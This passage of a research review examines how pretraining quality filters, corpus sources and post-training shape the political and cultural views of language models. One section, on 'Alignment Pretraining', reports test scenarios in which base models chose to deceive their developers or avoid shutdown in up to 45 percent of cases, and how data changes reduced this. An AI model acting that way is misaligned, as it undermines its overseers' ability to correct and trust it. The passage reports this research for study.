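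| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The final version of Olmo 3 also has a correlation of 0.93 with the DPO data, and the average including it is 0.88. This is weaker evidence that models absorb the politics of their training data than the high average suggests, because each correlation is based on only eight points and five of the seven come from one family of models. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, perhaps because the model gave so many invalid answers.

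The scoring also raises the correlations. Support is the left-wing position on four of the policies and the right-wing position on the other four, so any text that leans left throughout will have four positive and four negative scores. Suppose a corpus leans left by 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 on four issues, and a model leans left by 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The correlation is zero, because the model does not lean further left on the issues where the corpus does. But if support is the right-wing position on the first and last issues, their scores become negative, and the correlation rises to 0.95. An average of 0.88 may therefore show little more than that corpora and models both lean left on most issues. There is slight evidence of a closer match on law and order, where the stance is weak in most corpora and most models.

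Nor can the comparison show that a model learned its politics from its own corpus, because the corpora are so similar. If *x*, *y* and *z* are three sets of scores, their correlations must satisfy

*r*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *r*(*x*, *y*) *r*(*y*, *z*) − √((1 − *r*(*x*, *y*)²)(1 − *r*(*y*, *z*)²)).

The Olmo 3 base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.95 with The Pile. Olmo 3's correlation with The Pile must therefore be at least about 0.75, which is higher than Pythia's, even though only Pythia was trained on The Pile.

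### Different filters, similar politics

The similarity between the corpora is the most important result for quality filters. The average correlation between the four pretraining corpora is 0.96, and they all lean the same way on every issue. The scoring problem doesn't explain all of this agreement, because the correlation between RefinedWeb and The Pile only falls from 0.997 to 0.98 when all eight policies are scored so that positive means left-wing.

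The developers of these corpora selected text in quite different ways. The Pile combines books, papers and other sources with crawled pages chosen by a classifier like GPT-3's, while Dolma 3 uses a classifier like DCLM's. If quality filters strongly affected political viewpoint, these corpora should have different politics. The filters did change the strength of some stances. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 differ significantly from the other two corpora on foreign policy and economic policy, by up to about a factor of two.

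The ratios in the first table give a rough idea of how large filtering's effect could be. If Dolma 3's pipeline had started with text at RefinedWeb's ratio of 2.27 and ended at 1.77, it would have kept left-leaning documents at 0.78 times the rate of right-leaning ones (1.77/2.27). By comparison, FineWeb-Edu's filter kept documents labeled African American Language at about one thirtieth of the average rate.

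Some evidence suggests that selection matters more than this. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave lower scores to student newspapers from Republican areas, and The Pile, which used that kind of filter, has the highest ratio of the four main corpora. Counts in the paper's appendix imply a ratio of 2.75 for the corpus used to train Olmo 2, the previous generation. If the team used the same classifier for both generations, the drop to 1.77 is larger than any difference among the four main corpora. The drop could come from the new filters, the new mix of topics or newer web pages.

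All four corpora are filtered, so the comparison also can't rule out an effect that all the filters share. For instance, the filters might all discard short informal posts, which might lean further right than the articles that remain. Testing this would require running the political classifier on the documents that a filter rejects.

### Counting documents and counting websites

The left-leaning majority can be consistent with the finding that right-leaning news outlets block AI crawlers least, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rated websites, while Ceron and colleagues rated documents. Documents from the 94 news outlets make up 1.3 percent of Dolma 3, and political documents make up 6 percent, so at most about a fifth of the political documents come from those outlets. The rest come from smaller outlets and other sites, probably including blogs, campaign groups and universities. An outlet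 rated neutral can also publish articles that a classifier labels left-leaning.

Blocking would also have to be far more lopsided to reverse the left-leaning majority. Suppose all political text came from news outlets that blocked crawlers at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, 19.6 percent on the left and 4.1 percent on the right. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 2.27 to 1.90 (2.27 × 0.804 / 0.959), so most political documents would still lean left.

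### State media in open corpora

Broad left-right scores can miss a change in who wrote the text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for articles from news outlets that governments own or heavily influence, and found 118 million. They used an existing database to separate outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

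Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Much of the late increase came from independent broadcasters opting out of crawling, which reduced their pages several-fold. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages. The classification uses 2025 ratings for every year, and the database had just reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of state-media pages rises from 33 to 82 percent.

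State media is much more prominent in some smaller languages. It accounts for 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of Turkmen and 7.8 percent of Belarusian, compared with 1.0 percent of Russian and 0.2 percent of Chinese. About 59 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages come from controlled outlets, which is roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages. A quality filter is unlikely to remove much of this, because state media employs professional writers and editors. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter didn't distinguish news outlets with high factual ratings from those with low ones.

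Models' answers vary with language as they would if state media influenced them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. Models were also more positive about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They describe this cross-national result as correlational. People in those countries may also write more favorably about their governments for other reasons, such as fear of punishment.

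Some developers filter for viewpoint directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed websites known for disinformation and filtered Russian-language text by topic to reduce state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so text on these subjects mostly gives the state's position. Removing that text reduces the propaganda but doesn't supply the opinions that Russians could not publish.

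### Tracing answers to documents

Some researchers start with a particular question or answer and look for related training text. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on which at least 1,500 Americans had given their views. One case was about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team searched five corpora for keywords from each case. For a case about executions, terms such as "lethal injection" turned up 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the answers of eight models.

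Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their own corpus. Thirty-two cases give a more reliable estimate than eight issues, but random error alone could still put the higher figure anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80. Most of the models' answers did not correlate significantly with the views of the public. But GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma, so the match again isn't specific to a model's own corpus. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents lean toward its own answers, they would make the corpora look more like the models than they are.

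In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced 26,382 English answers that Olmo 2 32B gave to moral questions. They used OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data for exact phrases from its answers. Of the matching documents, 96.4 percent came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from mid-training and 2.8 percent from post-training. Over 90 percent of them came from the web crawl filtered with DCLM's classifier. Only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in the answers were part of a match, so the model was rarely copying.

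Pretraining supplies nearly all the text in which a phrase could match, so these shares don't necessarily show that it matters most. Post-training data makes up only about 0.01 percent of the total for a smaller Olmo 2 model, according to the sizes that Ceron and colleagues list. If the proportion is similar for the larger model, post-training text produced a few hundred times as many matches as expected from its size, possibly because it contains answers written in the same style as the model's. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching phrase doesn't show that the document containing it caused the model's judgment.

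### Which stage of training sets a model's values

A base model's opinions are better evidence about pretraining than phrase matches are. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on all eight policies, and post-training changed only how strongly they leaned. The SFT data expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight. This suggests that pretraining set the direction and post-training amplified it, but the evidence comes from only one model family, and the base model had also gone through mid-training, which can include assistant-style text. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data, which also points to pretraining as the source.

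*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values from an earlier stage survive later training. Reward models are meant to represent human preferences, but developers usually build them from existing language models. The researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model assigned to every token in its vocabulary. Compared with reward models built from Meta's Llama, those built from Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", more and words about individual achievement and freedom less.

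To compare the underlying language models directly, the team gave each token the score

½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. Averaging the two probabilities keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the result. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The base versions of two small models showed the same general difference between words about achievement and words about relationships, so it didn't begin with post-training.

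The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical preference data. The difference shrank during training but persisted with smaller datasets, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. This is good evidence that preference training starts from values a model already has. Those values could reflect filters or the choice of sources, but Google and Meta disclose too little about their pretraining data to tell.

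Base models also distinguish between kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their post-trained versions using five categories from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on contrasting scenarios from its average on scenarios in that category. They then checked how far Reddit posts that people had assigned to the category lay along the resulting direction in the model's internal space.

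Every base model separated posts in each of the five moral categories from other posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. Post-training strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened it for all five categories in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral concepts that pretraining already created. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favoring either, so these results are more about what a model can represent than which views it favors.

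Post-training can also reverse a base model's preferences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for reward training with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If every answer expressing view B earns Δ more reward than every answer expressing view A, and answers with the same view earn the same reward, the best policy under that penalty has

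odds of B to A after training = odds before training × exp(*β*Δ),

where *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a base model expresses A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. If *β*Δ is 5, the odds of B rise from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1, and B appears in 94 percent of answers. A filter that keeps one group's texts at half the rate of others only halves the odds. Consistent rewards can therefore easily outweigh a moderate skew in the pretraining data.

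The team tested this on questions about everyday decisions where cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to the group, conflict. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even if they had leaned the other way.

With more training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. Most of these failures occurred on questions where a model could no longer recognize which answer expressed the opposing view. For the Llama models, both abilities fell close to zero. Brief training in matching answers with views then restored both to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained preference. The prompts for the two tasks were similar, which may account for some of the recovery.

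This experiment used deliberately one-sided training, whereas companies train models for many goals and use the judgments of many people. It shows how post-training can change a model's values, but not how much of a commercial assistant's politics comes from post-training.

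## Experiments that train models on differently filtered data

Even if a filter removes most of a group's text and the resulting model serves that group badly, the filter may not be the cause. To test for cause, researchers have to train models that differ only in the filter and compare them. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, set out which kinds of evidence support which claims about training data. Tracing a model's behavior to particular documents can suggest which data contributed to it. Correlations like those Ceron and colleagues found between the politics of corpora and models can suggest what to test, but only a comparison that isolates a change in the data shows what that change does.

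Tracing a model's output back to its training documents can be misleading. In one example, researchers identified the documents that seemed to contribute most to a small model's toxic output. Dropping the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33 percent, but made the model's perplexity 21 percent worse.

### What a decisive experiment would need

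An experiment on whose perspectives a filter removes would go roughly like this:

1. Take one pool of crawled pages and apply the filter to it.
2. Train some models on the pages that the filter keeps, and others on a random sample of the pool with the same number of tokens.
3. Use the same architecture, amount of computation and post-training for all of them.
4. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, because two models trained on the same text also differ a little by chance.
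5. Test every model on dialects, regions and opinions.

The random sample matters because a filter changes both which text a model sees and how much. Without that sample, researchers couldn't tell whether a model trained on filtered text did worse because of which text was removed or because it had less to learn from.

The result of interest is usually a change in a gap. Let *Y*(*g*, *F*) be the score on group *g*'s test of a model trained with filter *F*, and let 0 stand for the random sample. The filter's effect on the gap between groups A and B is

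[*Y*(A, *F*) − *Y*(B, *F*)] − [*Y*(A, 0) − *Y*(B, 0)].

Suppose the filtered model solves 60 percent of problems written in mainstream American English and 54 percent of those written in African American Language (AAL), while the unfiltered model solves 56 and 52 percent. The filter widens the gap from 4 points to 6, but it also raises the score in both varieties. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether we judge the filter by the gap or by the score in each variety.

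The paired reasoning problems that Elle adapted from an earlier benchmark, ReDial, are a suitable dialect test, but more of them would be needed. If a model solves only one of the two versions in a fifth of the pairs, then with 300 pairs the standard error is about 2.6 points for one model's accuracy gap between dialects, and about 3.7 points for the difference between two models' gaps. Reducing the second error to 1 point would take roughly 4,000 pairs. Small models can't solve many of the problems, so it would be easier to measure how well they predict matched texts in the two dialects.

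The other obstacle is that these experiments are expensive. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that every change to a pretraining corpus requires a full post-training run to see its effect on the finished assistant. They propose a shortcut called grafting, which trains the base model on some new documents, records how its parameters change, and adds that change to the existing assistant. In their tests, grafting came closer to the results of a full run than training the assistant directly on the documents did. It probably works better for added documents than for filters, because a different filter changes all of pretraining.

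Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the quality filter and measures whose perspectives the resulting language models represent. Some studies vary a quality filter but measure other outcomes, while others measure opinions or regional performance but change something other than a quality filter.

### Quality filters and partisan text in 2023

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. Their quality filter was a classifier Google had used for its own models, which took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference for high-quality text. They applied it to C4 at four cutoffs, trained a model on each filtered version, fine-tuned these models on question answering, and compared them with a model trained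 on all of C4. They also tried an inverse filter that removed the documents the classifier rated highest.

| Text kept | All questions (%) | Books (%) | Biomedicine (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +1.2 |
| Best 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | −1.2 |
| Worst 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

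The lightest filter helped most. Even the strictest filter did slightly better on average than no filter, although it removed more than half the text, so the loss of data can't explain the gains.

In the column for books, filtering made models worse at questions about books, even though the classifier had learned from books and rated them highly. Removing the highest-rated text made models better at these questions. Biomedical text got low ratings, yet biomedical questions were among those that benefited most from filtering. Groups of people might show the same mismatch between ratings and performance, so a low retention rate for a group's text is weak evidence that the model will serve that group badly.

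Some of these differences may be noise. When the team removed all the books from The Pile, scores on questions about books rose by 1.0 percent, which is hard to explain except by chance or a poor match between the books and the questions.

Removing toxic text had a clearer downside. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61 percent of C4 and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 percent on average, although Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data may partly explain the drop. It also made models less likely to produce toxic text and worse at recognizing it. Quality filtering had the opposite effect on both. None of the tests measured dialect, region or opinion.

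Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured models' opinions in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and the same three categories from Reddit. They first removed hateful posts so they could test ordinary partisan writing. Then they scored each model on the Political Compass, a test with 62 statements and two axes that run from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled in a blank to agree or disagree with each statement, and a program judged whether GPT-2's written replies agreed.

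Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, where negative scores are more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push the model to either extreme.

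The team also fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. Each version was better at spotting misinformation from the other side's media. The versions' overall hate speech scores differed by less than two points, so a developer who checked only those would miss most of the pattern.

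This is causal evidence that the politics of training text can change a model's politics. A filter would probably have a smaller effect, because each corpus came entirely from one part of the political spectrum and the model was trained on it last. By comparison, the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents in the main pretraining corpora only ranges from 1.66 to 2.55. The Political Compass is also a rough measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on Western debates and that critics say its questions have a libertarian bias.

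### Dropping a language filter for an image model

The best experiment on regions used models that match images to captions. Developers usually train these models only on images with English captions, which is a language filter. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on such data, a second on images with captions in all languages, and a third on the same worldwide images with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models of each type with different random seeds, and each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs during training.

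| Test | English captions only (%) | All languages (%) | All, translated into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Dollar Street contains photographs from homes in 63 countries, labeled with each household's income. ImageNet is the standard test of image recognition, and most of its pictures come from a few Western countries. With translation, models trained on worldwide data did significantly better on the first four tests but 2.1 points worse on ImageNet.

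Dropping the filter without translating the captions raised accuracy on household objects by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 3.6 points. The tests used English labels, so a model that had learned the Turkish word for a stove might not have connected it with the English one. Much of the benefit of keeping the data the filter would have removed therefore depended on translating the captions.

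For household objects, the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes also changed more than the average did. The model trained on English captions recognized 29.9 percent of objects from homes with a monthly income of up to $200, compared with 62.4 percent from the richest homes. Training on the translated worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. It raised accuracy for Africa and South America and lowered it for North America and Europe. A trade-off like this is likely whenever the training budget is fixed, because each image added from one place replaces an image from another.

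The drop in scores on standard tests was mostly avoidable. When the team pretrained models on worldwide data and then briefly fine-tuned them on English captions, the models could match those trained only on English on the standard tests and still did better on the geographically diverse ones. Models pretrained on English captions remained behind on the diverse tests even after fine-tuning on worldwide data.

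This experiment has nearly everything the ideal design requires, but it tests a language filter rather than a quality filter. It also uses images, which carry information about a place regardless of their captions. A text model trained without Yorùbá pages can't get that information from images.

For text models, the evidence on regions comes from adding data. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which introduces a family of open multilingual models, tested different data mixtures for a final 10-billion-token stage of training. Regional and cultural text raised scores on tests of local knowledge, including Indonesian and Turkish exams. Synthetic multiple-choice questions about regional topics made up almost 10 percent of one mixture, so practice with the format may account for part of the gain. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), however, found that models fine-tuned on Indian languages still had more knowledge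 of American culture than of Indian culture, and that the fine-tuning had not reliably added knowledge of India. Text in a local language doesn't necessarily contain local facts, especially if it is a translation.

### Documents that change a model's values

The language model experiment closest to the ideal design is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make a model behave like the machines they describe. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and unfriendly mentions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The team replaced the removed text with repeated documents from the rest, so this model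 trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

The test presented scenarios in which an AI assistant could either do what its developers would want or do something harmful that benefited itself, such as deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. On the main set of questions, the base model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the model trained on filtered text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI had a much stronger effect than filtering. When they made up about 1 percent of the training data, the rate fell to 9 percent. On questions for which the team had written no documents, it fell from 40 to 6 percent.

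The difference persisted through post-training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, despite starting out worse. The effect of a kind of text on a base model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect after post-training.

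Each training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so the team could do only one per condition. The reported errors reflect variation across question wordings, so they don't show how much two models trained on the same data would differ. A gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 14-point effect of the filter is less certain.

In effect, the blocklist removed mentions of a group, and this changed how the model behaved when it played a member of that group. Blocklists that remove mentions of gay people or Muslims might similarly change how a model portrays them, but nobody seems to have trained matched models to test this.

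An experiment on animal welfare had a less durable effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated AI systems with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge scored both models' answers to 26 questions about how to treat animals.

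| Stage | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| After 2,500 unrelated instruction examples | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| After 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh list durability among their contributions, but in this comparison the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than companies use. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the answers did. The effect may have faded so quickly because Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model before any post-training.

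The content of post-training matters at least as much as the amount. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose crews for trading ships. Some were first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, while others were trained on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. All were then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on the charter text followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13 percent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

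The formula for preference training from Dierking and colleagues helps to explain this. If two views earn the same reward, the odds of one over the other stay where pretraining left them, but if one consistently earns more, the odds can change enormously. The ship experiment mostly used imitation instead of rewards, so the formula is only an analogy. When Baines and colleagues used rewards on ambiguous cases, without letting the model reason in writing, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points over a control, compared with 34 points under imitation.

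On this account, a filter's effects should last longest on subjects that post-training doesn't cover. A model's description of wedding customs in a small region might still reflect the filter, while its answers on abortion would depend more on what its developers rewarded in post-training.

Gaps in a model's knowledge can remain even after extensive fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on news, Twitter and science tasks from particular years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the test year. Models with 20 million parameters showed no clear effect, so testing filters only on very small models could miss effects that appear in larger ones.

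### What it costs to drop a quality filter

If filtering removes text by people whom a model should represent, a developer could filter less. This would lower benchmark scores for the same computation, but the size of the drop depends on how much text is available and how long the model trains.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues that filters will become unnecessary. The researchers drew 670 million tokens at random from a large Common Crawl pool and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the tokens, an imitation of the RefinedWeb pipeline kept 13 percent, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes on each version until more training stopped helping, and measured how well the models predicted English web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks.

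Training on unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited and the best when it was plentiful. Unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions in models with at least 330 million parameters, but it seemed unlikely ever to beat four of them in a 15-million-parameter model. Large models even learned from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. A page that contains "France" and "Paris" in random order still shows that the two are connected. The researchers suggest that a large model can handle bad text separately from good text, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for both. They prove that, in a much simpler linear model, extra kinds of text do no harm if there is enough capacity but interfere with one another if there is too little.

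In other experiments, strict filtering still improved benchmark accuracy. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) filtered 500 million German web pages for coherence, information and educational value. The pages that passed all three filters came to 28 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model trained on them 3.6 times averaged 39.2 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4 percent for a model trained once on 100 billion randomly sampled tokens. The advantage persisted when a model trained on the filtered text seven times. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that filtering raised benchmark accuracy in models of the same size trained without repeating any pages.

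The supply of filtered text can explain the disagreement, but model size can't, because unfiltered text did better at 330 million parameters in one study and worse at 350 million in the others. If a filter keeps a share *k* of the pool, a model trained on as many tokens as the whole pool contains has to go through the filtered text 1/*k* times. That is about 8 times for the RefinedWeb imitation and 48 times for DCLM. The German model had gone through its text only a few times, so it could still learn more from it. At 100 billion tokens for about 129 million pages, the whole German pool would hold about 385 billion tokens, and a model trained on that many would have to go through the filtered text almost 14 times. Unfiltered German text might do better at that point, but nobody has tested it.

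Other differences between the studies probably contribute. The German pool had already gone through language identification, deduplication and basic rules, so the experiment compared strict filtering with loose filtering. The German team also used benchmarks, while the English study mainly measured prediction, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the two measures can give conflicting results.

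A strict filter can also select poor training data. Another team had used weaker models to rate pages for a German dataset, and a model trained for 4.8 passes over that dataset did worse than one trained on random text. The model trained on educational pages also had a weakness that its average score doesn't show. It scored 36.5 percent on a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, compared with 38.3 percent for the model trained on merely coherent pages. An educational filter tends to remove family stories and other everyday narratives.

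For the largest models, dropping filters entirely is still a long way off. The larger the pool, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens and about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* extrapolates that a pool of 240 trillion tokens would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest training run it cites. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so this budget would cover four passes through the pool for a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

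Loosening filters makes sense much sooner. DCLM's filtered dataset holds about 3.8 trillion tokens, so training a model on 15 trillion would mean going through it about four times. Aynetdinov and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeating data began to help less after about four passes. Nvidia's developers kept more text in Nemotron-CC for much the same reason. As training runs grow, even developers who care only about benchmarks will have an incentive to filter out less of the web.

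The English study doesn't show whether this would help the people whose text is filtered out. It tested prediction only on C4, FineWeb-Edu and synthetic textbooks, and FineWeb-Edu has hardly any AAL. A model trained on everything might also predict AAL much better, but the study didn't measure that.

The paper's reassuring result about bad text also doesn't extend to opinions. The researchers expect even large models to be harmed by pages that look like good ones but continue the same sentence differently, such as a page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such errors in Common Crawl, where pages supporting the right answer to exam questions outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. On a contested political question, such differences are normal, and a larger model can't treat one side as noise. It learns the proportions in its data, so filtering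 out less text would change the balance of views as well as the amount of knowledge.

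## Correcting the skew with weights, quotas and new sources

Developers could correct a skewed corpus the way pollsters correct a skewed sample, by giving some documents more weight than others. Whether this can restore a group's representation depends mostly on how much of its text remains after filtering and whether anyone can tell which texts its members wrote.

### How survey weights work

The simplest method is post-stratification. A surveyor sorts respondents into groups and gives everyone in group *g* the weight

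*w*(*g*) = *P*(*g*) / *S*(*g*),

where *P* is the group's share of the target population and *S* is its share of the sample. In the earlier example, two filters cut a group from 10 to 2.7 percent of a corpus. Each of its documents gets a weight of 0.10/0.027 ≈ 3.7, and every other document gets 0.90/0.973 ≈ 0.925. Only the ratio between the weights matters. Here it is 4, so a developer could show a model the group's documents four times and everything else once.

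Weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer documents. Sarig and colleagues give the usual measure of this loss, Kish's design effect:

*D* = *n* Σ *w*ᵢ² / (Σ *w*ᵢ)².

In the example the average weight is 1, so *D* = 0.027 × 3.7² + 0.973 × 0.925² ≈ 1.20. A million weighted documents would give an average about as precise as 830,000 unweighted ones, which is a small loss of precision compared with the large error that weighting removes.

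Post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of traits, such as region and dialect together. Raking requires only the separate totals. For one trait at a time, the surveyor multiplies each weight by

(target share of the category) / (current weighted share of the category),

then does the same for the next trait, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. The combinations can still be wrong. A raked corpus could have the right share of Nigerian text and the right share of informal text even if nearly all the Nigerian text were formal news.

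Inverse-probability weighting gives each unit the weight 1/*p*, where *p* is its probability of entering the sample. Surveyors usually have to estimate *p*, but for some filters it is known. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, a document with quality score *s* would get the weight (2 − *s*)⁹, which is 512 when *s* is 0. The weighted corpus would match unfiltered Common Crawl on average, including its spam. A useful correction therefore has to reverse the filter's effect on which groups are represented while still limiting junk.

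The method also makes two assumptions. The first is that every unit has some chance of being selected. Filters with a fixed cutoff violate this assumption because documents below the cutoff have no chance. The second is that, among units with the same recorded traits, selection is unrelated to what the surveyor wants to measure.

Facebook combined these methods for the COVID-19 survey that it ran with two American universities. It invited only its own users and only some of them answered, so Barkay and colleagues calculated the weights in two stages:

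1. They estimated each user's probability of answering from age, gender, location and other account information, and used inverse-probability weights to make the respondents resemble all adult Facebook users.
2. They adjusted these weights to match the whole adult population. In the United States they post-stratified by state, age and gender. In other countries they raked on age, gender and, where possible, region.

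They also trimmed extreme weights to keep them all between one-thirtieth and 10 times the national average. In 44 countries and territories, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Romania, they left out the regional correction because the samples were too small or too uneven. If a region had no respondents on a given day, they dropped it from that day's national figure. As a result, places with little data were corrected less. Matching the population on age, gender and state did not fully correct the American survey, which still overestimated vaccination rates.

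### Repeating scarce text

Because FineWeb-Edu's filter kept documents labeled African American Language (AAL) at about one thirtieth of the average rate, a developer would have to show each remaining AAL document to the model about 31 times to restore their share of FineWeb. Kish's design effect for the whole corpus would be only about 1.01, because these documents would still make up less than 0.03 percent of it. It would therefore not reflect the main problem, that the model sees the same few AAL texts repeatedly. Facebook's trimming rule would cap the weight at about 10 and leave the group at a third of its target share.

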